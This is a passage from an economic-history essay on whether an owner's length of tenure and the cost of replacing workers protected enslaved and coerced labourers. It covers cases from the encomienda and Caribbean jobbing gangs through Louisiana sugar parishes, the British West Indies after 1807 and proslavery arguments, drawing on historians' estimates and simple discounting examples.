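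### Native labour on loan from the Crown

In Spanish America, the Crown granted colonists the labour and tribute of native communities under an arrangement called the *encomienda*. The holder had to protect the people in his charge and teach them Christianity. He didn't own them or their land, and he couldn't sell the grant. In practice, no one held him responsible for how many people were left when the grant ended.

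Yeager (1995), in *Encomienda or Slavery?*, argues that colonists who held encomiendas, the Spanish Crown's grants of native labour, used up that labour faster than slave owners would have. The Crown restricted inheritance and trading of the grants, so holders had less to gain from the workers' survival. It also restricted relocation, which kept workers in places where they produced less. Both effects reduced the Crown's revenue. Yeager thinks the Crown accepted the loss to secure its rule over the colonists and because it had an ideological bias against slavery.

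The strength of the incentive to use people up varied from grant to grant. The first grants in a new colony often lasted only three to five years. The end-of-term calculation implies that a colonist with so short a grant would drive people hard from the first day.

Later grants typically covered two generations, the holder's life and that of an heir. This is very long by the standards of the earlier numerical example, so the holder should spare his workers for most of it. The incentive to use them up would return only towards the end of the heir's life.

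But a long grant could still be insecure. Suppose a colonist with no replacements and a discount factor of 0.95 had a grant with no end date, but the Crown might take it away in any year. In the example he would switch to hard driving once this risk passed about 8 per cent a year. Abad and Maurer (2021), in *Forced Labor in Colonial Spanish America*, describe why holders might have feared this. The first grant in Peru, made in 1532, was meant to last two generations. Ten years later the Crown abolished inheritance, and the colonists resisted so violently that civil conflict followed and the Crown began to allow exemptions. By trying to stop holders from becoming too powerful, the Crown may have made them less interested in the survival of the people they controlled.

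In *Government, taxation, coercion, and ideology*, Pastore (1998) disputed Yeager's analysis. He called it a welcome contribution but thought its "conceptual and empirical weaknesses" cast doubt on its conclusions. Among other things, he questioned whether the restrictions made the Crown's choice paradoxical by encouraging faster destruction than slavery would have. Yeager published a reply the same year.

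An earlier work gives a reason to doubt that slavery would have been gentler. *Coerced Labor and Free Peasantry* (Pastore, 1990) reports that Spaniards' enslavement of native people contributed to depopulation in early Paraguay. The Crown then outlawed native slavery there and replaced it with two kinds of encomienda. In this case, the population was already falling under slavery, which Yeager's argument implies should have preserved it.

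Nicaragua is a more extreme case. From 1526, Spaniards there bought captives from native rulers and shipped them to Panama. Abad and Maurer cite ship manifests that record more than 99,000 people transported between 1530 and 1536. By the time the Crown banned native slavery in 1542, the country was nearly empty, and a survey a few years later found only 11,343 tribute-paying households. The traders held each captive only until the next sale. Buyers in Panama could keep captives indefinitely, so they had some reason to keep their own workers alive, but no reason to care whether the communities those workers came from survived.

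Disease makes it very hard to measure the effect of tenure in any of these places. According to Abad and Maurer, Eurasian diseases, war and social disruption killed between a third and nine-tenths of the people in places such as Mexico and Peru. *Indian Population Patterns in Colonial Spanish America* separates native groups into those that collapsed and slowly recovered, those that declined throughout the colonial period and those that died out within a generation or two. Differences in the length of grants might explain some of this variation, but so might differences in exposure to smallpox.

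A better test would follow the same communities from one holder to the next. If tenure mattered, treatment should have worsened under the second holder, whose family would lose the grant when he died. Early epidemics would have raised deaths under the first holder, so a rise in deaths under the second would be fairly strong evidence for Yeager. Comparing encomienda with slavery can't isolate the effect of tenure, because encomienda holders also couldn't sell their grants or move the people, and they risked losing the grant.

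### Hired gangs

On Caribbean sugar estates, the same planter often controlled some enslaved people for life and others for a few weeks. In *Gold versus Life*, Radburn and Roberts (2019) studied "jobbing gangs", groups of enslaved people whose owners hired them out to planters, mainly to dig holes for sugar cane. They estimate that about one in ten enslaved people in the British Caribbean worked in these gangs in the late eighteenth century.

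Digging cane holes was the hardest job on an estate. Two Jamaican planters' estimates imply about a hundred holes per person per day, and Radburn and Roberts calculate that this meant moving eleven tons of soil with a hoe. Sickness and deaths on sugar estates peaked during and just after the digging season. Women usually made up most of the digging gang, and in a sample of 391 deaths they were three times as likely to die in October, during the digging, as in May.

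Planters knew this and hired other people's slaves to spare their own. In 1783 the manager of Parham, a large estate in Antigua, wrote that losing one good worker would cost much more than paying a gang to dig many acres. The planter William Vassal used hired gangs for a third of his planting in 1773 because he didn't want to "overwork" his slaves. Planters relied more on hired gangs as slave prices rose. The real price of newly imported Africans nearly doubled between the late 1740s and the late 1780s.

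The planter protected the people he would still own next year and gave the deadliest work to gangs who would be gone, which looks like strong evidence that tenure matters. But the gangs' owners held them for life. These owners, known as jobbers, were mostly overseers, doctors and other white men without land. They bore the loss if one of their slaves died, yet they kept sending the gangs to dig. According to an observer quoted by Radburn and Roberts, people in these gangs "are worked so very much that they did not last long".

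High hire fees could make this profitable. Planters paid about twice as much for a gang as for the same number of slaves hired individually, probably in part to cover the damage to the gang's health. In Jamaica they paid £6 to £7 an acre, and a gang of about 33 people could dig an acre in a day. At £30 each, the gang cost £990 to buy and, at £6 an acre, could earn that back in about 165 days of digging, before the cost of food and clothing. One planter estimated that it actually took three or four years. A jobber from the 1760s and 1770s estimated a yearly return of 14 per cent, which was more than most sugar planters made.

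The extra income jobbers earned by driving their gangs hard was large compared with the price of replacing a worker. Many jobbers also built up their gangs on credit, which may have made them keener on quick returns. They did have a reason to protect their workers, since they hoped to sell the whole gang one day and experienced workers fetched a third to a half more than new arrivals. Evidently this wasn't enough to make the jobbers avoid the digging work.

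Slave hire doesn't isolate the effect of tenure on the people in the gangs. The hirer's short tenure mattered less than it seems, because the fee made him pay for at least some of the harm. However, the same planter treated hired gangs and the estate's own slaves differently, and the difference depended on money. In 1783 Simon Taylor, who managed estates in Jamaica, recommended buying thirty African women so that the estate could stop hiring gangs for most of its digging. He wanted to hire only as much as was needed to keep the estate's own slaves from being "pushed on to do more than they are able".

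Hire could also improve slaves' treatment by one measure and worsen it by another. Slaves hired out in towns or ports could generally move around and earn small sums, though under close watch. Members of the digging gangs also moved beyond a single estate, but mostly on long marches between digging jobs, and they typically lived worse than plantation slaves.

### Leased convicts and modern slavery

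After the American Civil War, southern states leased prisoners to mines, railway builders and planters, and these prisoners died in large numbers. In 1883, a southern employer reportedly said "One dies, get another" when comparing them with the slaves he and others had once owned.

His remark is at least as much about replacement as about ownership, though it's often quoted as if it were about ownership. The employer had no purchase price to lose, and the courts kept supplying more prisoners. With replacements that cheap, he had reason to drive prisoners hard however long he expected to keep them, so we can learn little about tenure from the high death rate among leased prisoners. We would learn more by comparing men with one year left to serve and men with ten, working for the same company in the same mine. If the company could replace both for free, we shouldn't expect it to have treated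 them differently.

The sociologist Kevin Bales draws a similar contrast between older and modern slavery. He argues that when slaves were expensive, owners kept them for a long time and maintained them, whereas modern slaveholders can get people cheaply, so they use them briefly and then discard them. Here, too, price and tenure change together, and the low price may cause the short tenure, since slaveholders have little reason to keep a sick worker who costs almost nothing to replace.

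The contrast fits the American South better than the Caribbean, where jobbers owned enslaved people for life and worked them to death despite their high price. Modern slavery isn't always short-term, either. In South Asia, debts can bind a family to an employer for generations.

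## Cheap replacement: sugar, the slave trade and its closing

Slave ships brought about 750,000 Africans to Jamaica, yet the island had just over 300,000 black inhabitants when slavery ended there in 1838. They brought about 427,000 Africans to North America, and by 1865 the black population of the United States was more than ten times that number. Owners in both places held people for life, so length of ownership can't explain the difference.

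In the decades before the Civil War, the enslaved population of the United States grew by about 25 per cent every ten years through *natural increase*, the excess of births over deaths. In the Caribbean and Brazil, *natural decrease*, the excess of deaths over births, was often large enough to shrink the enslaved population by 20 per cent a decade, and owners bought more people to make up the loss.

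One reason may be that where slave ships kept the price of a replacement low, an owner lost little money when a worker died. Sheridan, in *The Slave Trade to Jamaica, 1702-1808*, estimates that Jamaica needed some 575,000 new labourers during the eighteenth century to enlarge its slave population by about 250,000. He adds that raising a child on the island generally cost a planter more than buying someone from Africa.

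But North American planters could also buy people from slave ships, and births already exceeded deaths among enslaved people there by about 1710, roughly a century before the United States banned imports. The same was true in the nineteenth century in Minas Gerais, a Brazilian region that didn't specialise in sugar, although Brazil went on importing Africans on a huge scale. So being able to buy replacements was not enough by itself to make owners work people to death.

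### Louisiana's sugar parishes

The historian Michael Tadman thinks the crop made the difference, and he found a good place to test this in southern Louisiana. Nearly all the slaves who worked on sugar in the United States were there, and they never made up more than about 6 per cent of the country's slaves. Most of the people planters bought for this work came from older slave states such as Virginia and Maryland. They were American-born, so they hadn't just survived an Atlantic crossing or been exposed to a new continent's diseases.

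The census gives the number of slaves in each parish every ten years. To separate natural growth from purchases, Tadman also needed to know how many people the sugar planters had bought, which nobody had recorded. He started with the manifests of ships carrying slaves to New Orleans. He checked them against a list of shipments from Baltimore that the antislavery novelist Harriet Beecher Stowe had obtained from the customs house, and concluded that at most 67 per cent of the manifests had survived. He then scaled up the total to account for the missing ones.

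He then used the sex of the passengers to work out how many went to sugar estates. Sugar planters bought about 67.55 per cent men, while other buyers bought men and women in equal numbers. In the manifests from the 1840s, 58.43 per cent of the people were male. If *s* is the share who went to sugar planters, then

0.5843 = 0.6755*s* + 0.5(1 − *s*), which gives *s* = 0.48

After adding people who came by other sea routes, overland or down the Mississippi, he estimated that the thirteen leading sugar parishes bought about 27,000 people in the 1840s. For the 1850s he had manifests for only three years, so he supplemented them with a slave trader's letters about the New Orleans market and reached a similar total.

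These parishes had 73,829 slaves in 1850. Adding the 26,970 people bought during the decade gives 100,799, but the 1860 census counted only 87,340. That is a natural decrease of about 13 per cent, while the country's enslaved population grew by 23.4 per cent.

Tadman's estimate of purchases is rough, but it would have to be twice the true number for the natural decrease in the 1850s to disappear. His result for the 1840s is less secure, because the 6 per cent decrease he finds would disappear if he had overestimated purchases by about a fifth. He thinks he probably counted too few purchases, in which case the true decrease was larger.

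Southern Louisiana was also malarial. A group of cotton parishes in the west of the state lay in the same high-risk belt, but in 1860 they had 1,226 enslaved children under ten for every 1,000 women aged 15 to 49, compared with 922 in the sugar parishes and 1,320 in the South as a whole. The sugar parishes had fewer children partly because planters bought women without their children, but their ratio was also well below the 1,104 average for the slave-importing states. South Carolina's rice district had even worse malaria than the sugar parishes, but its slave population still grew.

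Tadman also estimated that, with typical American birth and death rates, the sugar parishes would have had about 34,000 more slaves in 1860 than they did. Extra deaths among people aged ten and over account for 44 per cent of this gap, and a shortage of children accounts for the rest. He attributes about 40 per cent of the shortage of children to the small number of women, and the other 60 per cent to low fertility among the women there and deaths among their children.

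Sugar planters wanted men for the harvest. Cut cane spoils quickly, so from about October to January the workers had to cut and haul it fast enough to keep the mill running day and night. Witnesses told the US Treasury in the 1840s that the boiling season lasted about seventy days, with eighteen hours of work a day. A population that reproduces itself has about as many women as men, so a planter could keep a mostly male workforce only by continuing to buy enslaved men.

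That is why Tadman names sugar, slavery and access to a slave trade together. Jamaica's population grew naturally after emancipation, so growing sugar without slavery did not produce the same losses. On Barbados, enslaved people still grew sugar after the African trade closed, but births exceeded deaths. Tadman thinks the losses came from combining exhausting work with the power to choose a male workforce and keep replenishing it with new captives.

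Louisiana doesn't fit the cheap-replacement explanation, because replacements there were expensive. Drescher reports in *The Fragmentation of Atlantic Slavery and the British Intercolonial Slave Trade* that in the early 1830s a field hand cost 1.8 times as much in New Orleans as in Richmond, Virginia. But the owner's choice depends on the price compared with what he gains from hard driving. In the earlier example, hard driving netted 14 coins a year instead of 10, and sparing the worker paid if a replacement cost more than about 57 coins. If hard driving netted 18 coins, that threshold would rise to about 114. At a price of 65, even an owner who didn't discount the future would then drive his workers hard. A lucrative enough crop can therefore cancel the protection that people get from both a high replacement price and a patient owner.

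### Did American slaves multiply because they ate well?

Tadman's explanation conflicts with that of Fogel and Engerman, the economic historians who found that American slaves ate more calories than free people. They thought good food had helped the American slave population grow, and that the Caribbean's problem was too few births more than too many deaths. Sheridan (1985), in *Doctors and Slaves*, reports Engerman's figures for about 1830. The United States had about 50 births a year per thousand slaves, compared with 23 in Jamaica. Deaths per thousand were 20 to 30 in the United States and 26 in Jamaica.

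Fogel and Engerman attributed much of the gap in births to an African custom of breastfeeding children for two years or more, which can delay the next pregnancy. But women on Louisiana's sugar estates also had few children, and they had no closer ties to Africa than other American slaves. Overwork, poor nutrition and the early deaths of husbands could therefore reduce births on their own. The custom may still have had some effect in Jamaica, where many more of the women were African.

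Tadman also objects to Fogel and Engerman's use of Jamaican death rates from 1817 to 1834. The slave trade had closed a decade before 1817, so the island no longer had thousands of new arrivals each year, perhaps a third of whom used to die within about a year.

The argument about food depends heavily on heights, because underfed children tend to become shorter adults. In three sets of records, enslaved American men averaged about 67 inches, which was tall for the time. Tadman thinks all three left out shorter men, because traders picked strong people for the New Orleans market, owners tended to free those they had favoured, and the Union Army normally had a minimum height. He found lists that planters had used for making shirts in the 1850s, and the 55 men on them averaged only 64.6 inches. He admits that this sample is too small for a confident conclusion, and all the men worked on rice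 plantations, where conditions may have been worse than on cotton plantations.

Tadman also points out that a population can grow quickly in terrible conditions if women have enough children, which matters more here than the dispute over diet. American slaves died at much higher rates than whites at every age, but very high birth rates made up for the deaths. Natural increase therefore doesn't prove that owners took good care of people. Natural decrease is better evidence of bad treatment, but a shortage of women can cause it even where the work is bearable.

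### Buying and rearing

The sociologist Orlando Patterson argued that Jamaican planters preferred buying slaves to raising them. In his account, planters saw children as a distraction from women's work and often punished women who became pregnant. Morgan (2006), in *Slave Women and Reproduction in Jamaica, c.1776–1834*, likewise argues that before 1807 planters compared the costs of buying and raising slaves and saw buying as a necessity, but he blames the low birth rate mainly on poor food and the routine of sugar work. About half of the enslaved women in the British Caribbean had no children in the mid-eighteenth century. At emancipation, as many as a third still had none, compared with a tenth in the United States.

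Tadman doubts that planters had a policy against births. A one-year-old child was worth about 5 to 10 per cent of the price of an adult man in the British West Indies, and about the same in the United States, so owners in both places gained from a birth. He also distrusts Patterson's evidence that enslaved people themselves didn't want children, because it came from slave owners who wanted someone else to blame.

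An infant's price shows that a living child made its owner better off, but not that he would give up any of the mother's work to improve its chances of survival. If a man cost £50, a one-year-old was worth £2.50 to £5. Excusing a woman from digging cane holes for several months might cost more than that, and the baby might still die. So a planter could welcome births and still make them rare by refusing to lighten women's work. His attitude would have differed from that of the planter Patterson described, but the two might have treated pregnant women much the same.

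### What owners did when they couldn't buy

In 1807 Parliament banned British slave trading from Africa. The economist Gerald Friedman notes, in a comment printed with Higman's *Population and Labor in the British Caribbean in the Early Nineteenth Century* (1986), that abolitionists expected owners to respond by encouraging births. The ban tested, on a large scale, whether owners look after people they can't replace.

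Owners couldn't easily buy from other British colonies either. Drescher describes a licensing system under which the newer colonies could at first import no more than 3 per cent of their slave population a year, and never more than they had lost. The government dropped the 3 per cent limit in 1818 but banned transfers that split families or left the slaves worse off. From 1808 to 1833, Trinidad and Demerara (now part of Guyana) together received fewer than a thousand slaves a year. Cuba, which still bought from Africa, imported more than 12,000 a year.

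Slave prices in the colonies now diverged. *Slave prices, the African slave trade, and productivity in the Caribbean, 1674–1807* (Eltis, Lewis and Richardson, 2005) used the prices of nearly 230,000 Africans to show that slave productivity had followed a similar path across the region before 1807, a sign of an open market. By the 1820s, slaves in some colonies cost several times as much as in others. We know this because the British government later compensated owners in proportion to the sale prices of 1823 to 1830.

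The table combines this compensation with birth and death rates that Higman calculated from the official slave registers and Sheridan reprinted. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for about 1816 to 1821 and the second is for the last period available, between 1824 and 1832. The registers omit many babies who died soon after birth, but this has little effect on natural increase because they omit both the birth and the death. The reprint gives a natural decrease of 13.5 for Demerara's last period, but the table uses 14.5, the figure implied by the reprinted birth and death rates.

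| Colony | Births per 1,000 a year | Deaths per 1,000 a year | Natural increase per 1,000 a year | Males per 100 females, last period | Compensation per working slave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbados | 31.7, then 40.7 | 28.3, then 30.6 | 3.4, then 10.1 | 86 | £24.9 |
| Antigua | 18.5, then 25.5 | 22.8, then 25.2 | −4.3, then 0.3 | 89 | £17.8 |
| Jamaica | 23.6, then 23.2 | 24.3, then 28.0 | −0.7, then −4.8 | 96 | £22.9 |
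| Trinidad | 19.3, then 18.0 | 37.6, then 25.5 | −18.3, then −7.5 | 117 | £55.5 |
| Demerara | 20.9, then 20.2 | 30.3, then 34.7 | −9.4, then −14.5 | 113 | £58.5 (all British Guiana) |

Trinidad and Demerara had the worst record even though enslaved people cost the most to replace there, so a high replacement cost was not enough to protect them. Compensation for a child under six was £22.2 in Trinidad and £3.9 in Barbados, which gave owners in Trinidad far more to gain from raising one, yet the birth rate in Barbados was about twice as high.

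This doesn't refute the calculation, because high slave prices were partly a result of good land. Slaves in the newer colonies produced much more sugar per head, which made them more valuable but also made each extra hour of their work more profitable. These colonies had also bought heavily just before the trade closed. More than half of their slaves were African-born, with far more men than women, and these people were aging as a group.

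Comparing the same colony before and after 1807 would be more informative, but the registers began only in the 1810s. Sheridan estimates that Jamaica's slave population, leaving imports aside, fell by 3.6 per cent a year in the first quarter of the eighteenth century and by 2 per cent a year in the last. From 1817 to 1820 the yearly loss was less than 0.1 per cent.

Much of that last improvement probably came from the closing of the trade itself, not from changes in how owners behaved. Around 1800 about 11,400 Africans were arriving in Jamaica each year. If a third of them died soon after arriving, those deaths alone would have reduced the island's slave population by more than 1 per cent a year, and closing the trade ended them. The earlier improvement, from 3.6 to 2 per cent, came while planters could still buy as many people as they could afford. Sheridan attributes it partly to better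 food, housing and medical care, and partly to a growing share of women and of people born on the island. Slave prices were rising in the later eighteenth century, so owners may already have been responding to the cost of replacement.

### Why Barbados was different

Barbados was the only major sugar colony where births clearly exceeded deaths throughout the years covered by the registers. Tadman attributes this to the makeup of its population. By 1807 only about a tenth of its slaves were African-born, and by 1817 it had 84 males for every 100 females. The island had largely stopped relying on imported slaves, so it had plenty of potential mothers and few new arrivals at risk.

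The sex ratio can't be the main reason, because Antigua's was almost the same as Barbados's and its birth rate was much lower. Counting births per female removes the effect of the sex ratio, and in the mid-1820s Barbados still had about 74 births a year per thousand females, while the other four colonies in the table had between 45 and 51. Trinidad, with 124 males per 100 females, had slightly more births per female than Antigua, which had 89 males per 100 females. The ages of the women may explain some of the gap between Barbados and the other colonies.

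The way Barbadian planters organised work may be part of the answer. Higman found that more than 40 per cent of enslaved children there worked in the fields by the age of nine and more than 70 per cent by fourteen, compared with 5 and 25 per cent in Trinidad. He thinks these large gangs of children, usually supervised by women, helped planters keep up output while working their strongest adults relatively short hours. Shorter hours could have made it easier for women to carry a pregnancy to term. If so, the island's natural increase came partly from planters moving work from parents to their children. Higman sees no sign that owners encouraged births to sell people to the newer colonies.

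### Better food and more sugar

Jamaica had almost half of the slaves in the British Caribbean, and their deaths exceeded births by more in 1832 than in 1817. Some historians read this as evidence that treatment was getting worse. Ward (2022), in *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32*, separated the African-born from those born on the island and found that the losses occurred mainly because the last Africans brought to the island were growing old. People born in Jamaica were replacing themselves by the late 1820s.

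The records of York, a Jamaican sugar estate that Sheridan studied, show how quickly a workforce could age without imports. In 1778 it had 485 slaves, about two-thirds of them between 15 and 44. By 1829 it had 303, fewer than half of them in that age group, and the share aged 45 or over had risen from 9 to 24 per cent. An estate like this would record more deaths per head even if its owner treated everyone as before.

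Ward also found that many more infants and young children were surviving. That is good evidence of a long planning horizon, since a baby saved in 1825 would do little work for years. Resident Judge's *‘British West Indian Slavery 1750-1834’ by J. R. Ward* (2012), a blog review of an earlier book by the same historian, reports his finding that death rates fell but birth rates didn't rise until slavery ended. The two results are compatible, because a population can start to replace itself without more births if more children survive. But Higman found some Jamaican estates and parishes where even the island-born population didn't grow.

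Diet seems to have improved as well. In *The amelioration of British West Indian slavery*, Ward (2018) examined the recorded heights of runaways and former slaves held in Jamaican workhouses between 1788 and 1838. Adults born in Jamaica became taller over the period, and their height advantage over those born in Africa grew. He concludes that owners had deliberately improved conditions. Townspeople were overrepresented among the detainees, although he used estate records to check for this. The timing also makes it hard to credit the 1807 ban with the improvement, because adults measured early in the period had grown up while the trade was open.

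Workloads are harder to measure, but the available evidence suggests the opposite. As labour became scarcer, owners in the newer sugar colonies moved a larger share of their slaves into sugar. Higman estimates that this share rose from 55 per cent in 1810 to 71 per cent in 1830. Sugar estates were usually the deadliest places to work. On Grenada in 1817, holdings of 11 to 50 slaves lost 19 people per thousand in a year, while holdings of 201 to 300, the size best suited to sugar, lost 39.

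The ban also shifted more of the heaviest work to women. Planters reserved nearly all skilled trades for men, so as the share of women among the enslaved rose, women came to outnumber men in the field gangs of Jamaica and the older sugar colonies. They dug cane holes and worked nights in the mills as men did, with some concessions during pregnancy and nursing. Owners now depended on these women for both the next crop and the next generation of workers, and most gave priority to the crop.

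The abolitionists were therefore right that owners would do more to keep people alive, but wrong to expect the population to grow soon as a result. The number of slaves in the British Caribbean fell from 775,000 in 1807 to 665,000 in 1834. Natural increase on a sugar estate outside Barbados remained so unusual that defenders of slavery seized on a single example, the Grand Sable estate on St Vincent. *‘Not that of mere accident, but of humane treatment’* (Smith, 2018) investigates that estate.

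Some historians argue that planters had little reason to invest in their slaves because growing antislavery campaigns led them to expect emancipation. Ward rejects this because owners went on raising children who could become profitable only much later, and he thinks emancipation took them by surprise. If he is right, these owners had long horizons and few ways to replace their slaves, which are close to the most favorable conditions for the claim that self-interest protects dependents.

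Even then, owners did not offer freedom. Ward argued in his earlier book that working planters saw better upkeep as a way to strengthen slavery by making it more efficient. In December 1831, thousands of enslaved people in western Jamaica rose up anyway. Runaway rates had been steady through the 1820s and had usually been below the island's average on the estates that rebelled. The army and militia reportedly killed about 500 people, and in 1833 Parliament voted to end slavery in the colonies.

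## What a lifelong owner's interest left unprotected

In March 1858 James Henry Hammond, a planter and senator from South Carolina, told the US Senate that the North had slaves too. Southern slaves, he said, were "hired for life and well compensated", while northern workers were "hired by the day, not cared for". Slavery's defenders used this argument from tenure to claim that lifelong ownership protected the people owned.

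The Virginian writer George Fitzhugh had argued the same in *Cannibals All!* (1857). He called the northern capitalist "a master, without the obligations of a master", because hunger drove his workers and he owed them nothing when they fell ill. Fitzhugh also argued that rent left Irish tenants with less than half of what Jamaican slaves received, and that the Irish had no master whose duty, interest or affection would make him provide for them.

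For working adults in the South, who were expensive to replace, the argument has some support. But Fitzhugh also wrote that "the children and the aged and infirm work not at all" and still have every comfort. An owner's financial interest can't explain why the old would be kept in comfort. Suppose an old man costs 3 coins a year to keep, produces nothing, and has a 10 per cent chance of dying each year. The present value of his remaining upkeep is about 11 coins for an owner with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 21 for an owner with a discount factor of 0.95. The more patient owner has more reason to get rid of him. The Roman senator Cato, in his manual on farming, advised owners to sell old and sickly slaves along with worn-out tools.

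### Weld's reply

The abolitionist Theodore Weld answered the argument in *American Slavery As It Is* (1839), almost twenty years before Hammond's speech. The fifth of seven objections he took up to the charge of cruelty was that masters had an interest in treating their slaves well. Weld replied that a drunkard has an interest in giving up drink. Anger, pride and the love of power often overcome the love of money, so a man's interest is poor evidence of what he does.

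Weld then argued that even masters who followed their interest would treat many people badly. They would gain by shortening the lives of the old and worn-out. Poison would be cheaper than medicine for the incurably ill, and feeble infants would cost more to nurse than they would ever be worth as workers. He also counted hired slaves, whose deaths cost the hirer nothing, and slaves whose overseers were paid by the crop among those whom the owner's interest did not protect.

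The list fits the owner's calculation, because in each case either the person's future work is worth little or the man who sets the pace doesn't bear the loss. But Weld went further and claimed that masters had an interest in treating "the great body of the slaves" cruelly. He argued that slaves had no motive to work except fear, so a driver had to inflict pain to get any crop. His claim is probably too strong, since many owners also used rewards, particularly for work that needed care.

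Most of Weld's evidence came from slave-state newspapers. He reprinted an advertisement in which a Charleston doctor offered cash for slaves considered incurable by their physicians. Such notices are hard to dismiss as abolitionist inventions, but Weld was looking for the worst cases and couldn't show how common those cases were.

### Enslaved children

Enslaved children give a better test, because historians can estimate how many died and how well they grew. The conditions also favoured Hammond's argument, because Southern owners held these children for life and, after 1808, couldn't legally import replacements from abroad.

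*A Dreadful Childhood* (1986), by the economic historian Richard Steckel, reports an early estimate of about 153 infant deaths per thousand births, based on plantation records, and a later estimate of about 183, based on census data. Records like these easily miss babies who die within days. In *Estimating Neonatal Mortality Rates from the Heights of Children* (1986), Steckel therefore used the heights of surviving children to estimate what newborns had weighed, and then used the death rate at each birth weight to estimate how many had died.

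The average enslaved newborn weighed about 5.1 pounds, below the 5.5 pounds that doctors now use to define low birth weight. Steckel concluded that earlier estimates of infant deaths were too low. According to an essay on Brewminate, a history website, enslaved infants and children died at twice the rate of southern white children.

Enslaved children who survived grew into fairly large adults. Steckel found no poor population of the twentieth century with the same combination of very small children and relatively large adults. Ordinary poverty would be expected to stunt both. He suggested that slavery had produced an unusual division of food between ages. The obvious explanation is that owners underfed children until they started working.

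Whether extra food for a child pays off depends on the owner's patience and on how much the food strengthens the child. Suppose an extra coin's worth of food each year from age three to nine makes a child strong enough to produce one more coin a year from age ten. Assume no deaths before ten and a 3 per cent annual risk of death after that. For an owner with a discount factor of 0.95, the food costs 6.0 coins in present value and brings in 8.9, so buying it is profitable. With a discount factor of 0.8, it costs about 4 coins and brings in less than 1.

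But underfed children can catch up if they eat well later. If good food from age ten makes up three-quarters of the lost strength, early food adds only the remaining quarter. Its value falls to 2.2 coins at a discount factor of 0.95, and to 5.9 at 0.99, where the food costs 6.8. Even the very patient owner then makes more money by leaving the child hungry until he can work. This example leaves out that early food would also save some lives, but Barzel's figure of about $50 for a baby suggests an owner would have paid little to save them.

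*A Dreadful Childhood* offers an alternative to the investment reading, tracing the damage back to the womb. Women worked hard through pregnancy, especially at planting, hoeing and harvest, and disease and diet varied with the season, so most babies were harmed before birth. Soon after birth they were fed starchy food prepared in dirty conditions, which could kill an infant even on an estate with plenty of food.

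Some of these causes were still owners' decisions. According to the essay on Brewminate, owners gave pregnant women no extra rations and kept them at intensive field work even in the last week before birth. An owner might have done this deliberately, after weighing a few weeks of a woman's work against the price of a baby. Or he might not have known how much harm he was doing, in which case better information would have helped the child more than greater patience.

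Looking at what made children grow faster or slower from year to year can help separate these explanations. The law required ships carrying slaves along the American coast to keep manifests listing each person's height. *Fluctuations in a Dreadful Childhood*, a later study, uses 28,000 of these manifests to compare children born in the same year but measured at adjacent ages, and links their growth to economic conditions and disease. If owners were weighing costs, growth should have changed with prices, while changes linked only to disease would favour the rival account.

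The contrast between children and adults may also be smaller than it appears, if Tadman is right that the height records left out shorter adults. This omission could explain some of the apparent catch-up, but not the small babies or the early deaths.

### Paying for a stronger hold

Weld's introduction, which the American Anti-Slavery Society printed in *The Anti-Slavery Examiner*, ridiculed the idea that a master would take a man's rights and still protect his comfort: "He can make you go without your *liberty*, but never without a shirt." Yet this is roughly what we would expect from a patient owner, who benefits from keeping a worker healthy but could lose him if he were free to leave.

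Ligon, whose comparison of servants and slaves on Barbados appears above, also described an enslaved man he called Sambo. The man saw a compass, asked why the needle pointed north, and then asked to become a Christian, because he thought Christians had such knowledge. Ligon took the request to the master of the plantation, who replied that he could no longer treat a Christian as a slave and that planters would "lose the hold they had of them". He said every planter on the island would curse him for setting the example.

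The master would have lost nothing that year by allowing the baptism, but he refused because of what he might lose later. An owner who expected to leave the island soon would have had less reason to worry about that. In 1667 Virginia removed the worry by declaring that baptism did not free a slave. The legislators said they hoped that masters, now secure in their ownership, would allow more conversions.

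An owner's concern for his workers' survival could lead him to terrorize them. Ligon wrote that Colonel Walrond, the planter who bought his servants warm gowns, lost three or four of his best slaves to suicide because they believed they would return to their own country after death. Walrond tried to take away this last hope of escape by putting the head of one of the dead men on a twelve-foot pole and marching the others around it, to prove that the man had not gone home. According to Ligon, no more of them hanged themselves.

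Other measures were profitable only over many years. In 1662 Virginia made a child's status follow the mother's, whereas English custom generally followed the father's. The owner of an enslaved woman therefore owned her children too, whoever their father was. Profit fifteen years away is worth 46% of its value today at an annual discount factor of 0.95, and less than 4% at 0.8. A patient owner therefore had much more to gain from hereditary slavery than an impatient one, unless the impatient owner could sell the child to someone willing to wait. South Carolina's law, as quoted in an American Anti-Slavery Society pamphlet, treated slaves as the personal property of their owners and their owners' executors, so ownership didn't end when the owner died.

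Legislatures that banned teaching slaves to read and write gave up some useful skills for the sake of control. North Carolina's legislators wrote in 1830 that such teaching tended "to excite dissatisfaction in their minds". A slave who could write could also forge a travel pass. Legislatures also restricted manumission, the freeing of slaves. From 1806 Virginia required most newly freed people to leave the state within a year, and from 1820 South Carolina allowed no manumission without an act of its legislature. Free black neighbours could shelter runaways, and they showed those still enslaved that freedom was possible.

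Owners could also threaten to sell someone's wife, husband or child. An owner lost nothing by making this threat as long as people obeyed. It worked best on those with families nearby, so an owner who allowed or encouraged families to form also strengthened his control.

Thomas Jefferson's letters show how closely care and control could go together. In January 1819 he wrote to Joel Yancey, who managed one of his plantations, about the deaths of five small children in four years. Jefferson feared that the overseers weren't giving women enough time to look after their children. He wanted the overseers told that "it is not their labor, but their increase which is the first consideration". He added that Providence had made interest and duty coincide.

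Here Jefferson's long horizon led him to favour lighter work for mothers, while overseers were thinking about the next crop. But he valued the children because he would own them. The following year he wrote that a woman who had a child every two years was more profitable than the best man on the farm, since her children added to the owner's capital. Historians disagree about how often owners forced people to have children. Even without force, an owner who valued births for this reason had a growing stake in keeping slavery hereditary.

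### Why coercion and effort rise together

In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) find that an employer uses more force against workers with nowhere else to go, though we might expect him to need less. In their model, the employer first spends money on coercion, which they call "guns", to make refusing the job more painful. He then offers a contract, and the worker chooses how hard to work. More effort makes success more likely, and the employer pays the worker only after a success.

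Suppose the guns frighten the worker enough that the employer can cut the promised reward by one coin. This saves 0.3 coins on average if the worker succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and 0.6 if he succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Coercion is therefore worth more to an employer who wants more effort. Coercion also makes effort cheaper, so the employer asks for more. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that the worker always loses more from coercion than the employer gains.

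A worker's alternatives matter for the same reason. Someone who could farm his own land needs a larger reward to accept the job. Because his effort is then more expensive, the employer settles for less of it, and so guns save the employer less. Taking the land away reverses this, so the worker faces more coercion and works harder. Laws that expelled freed people or returned runaways would have had this effect on everyone still enslaved.

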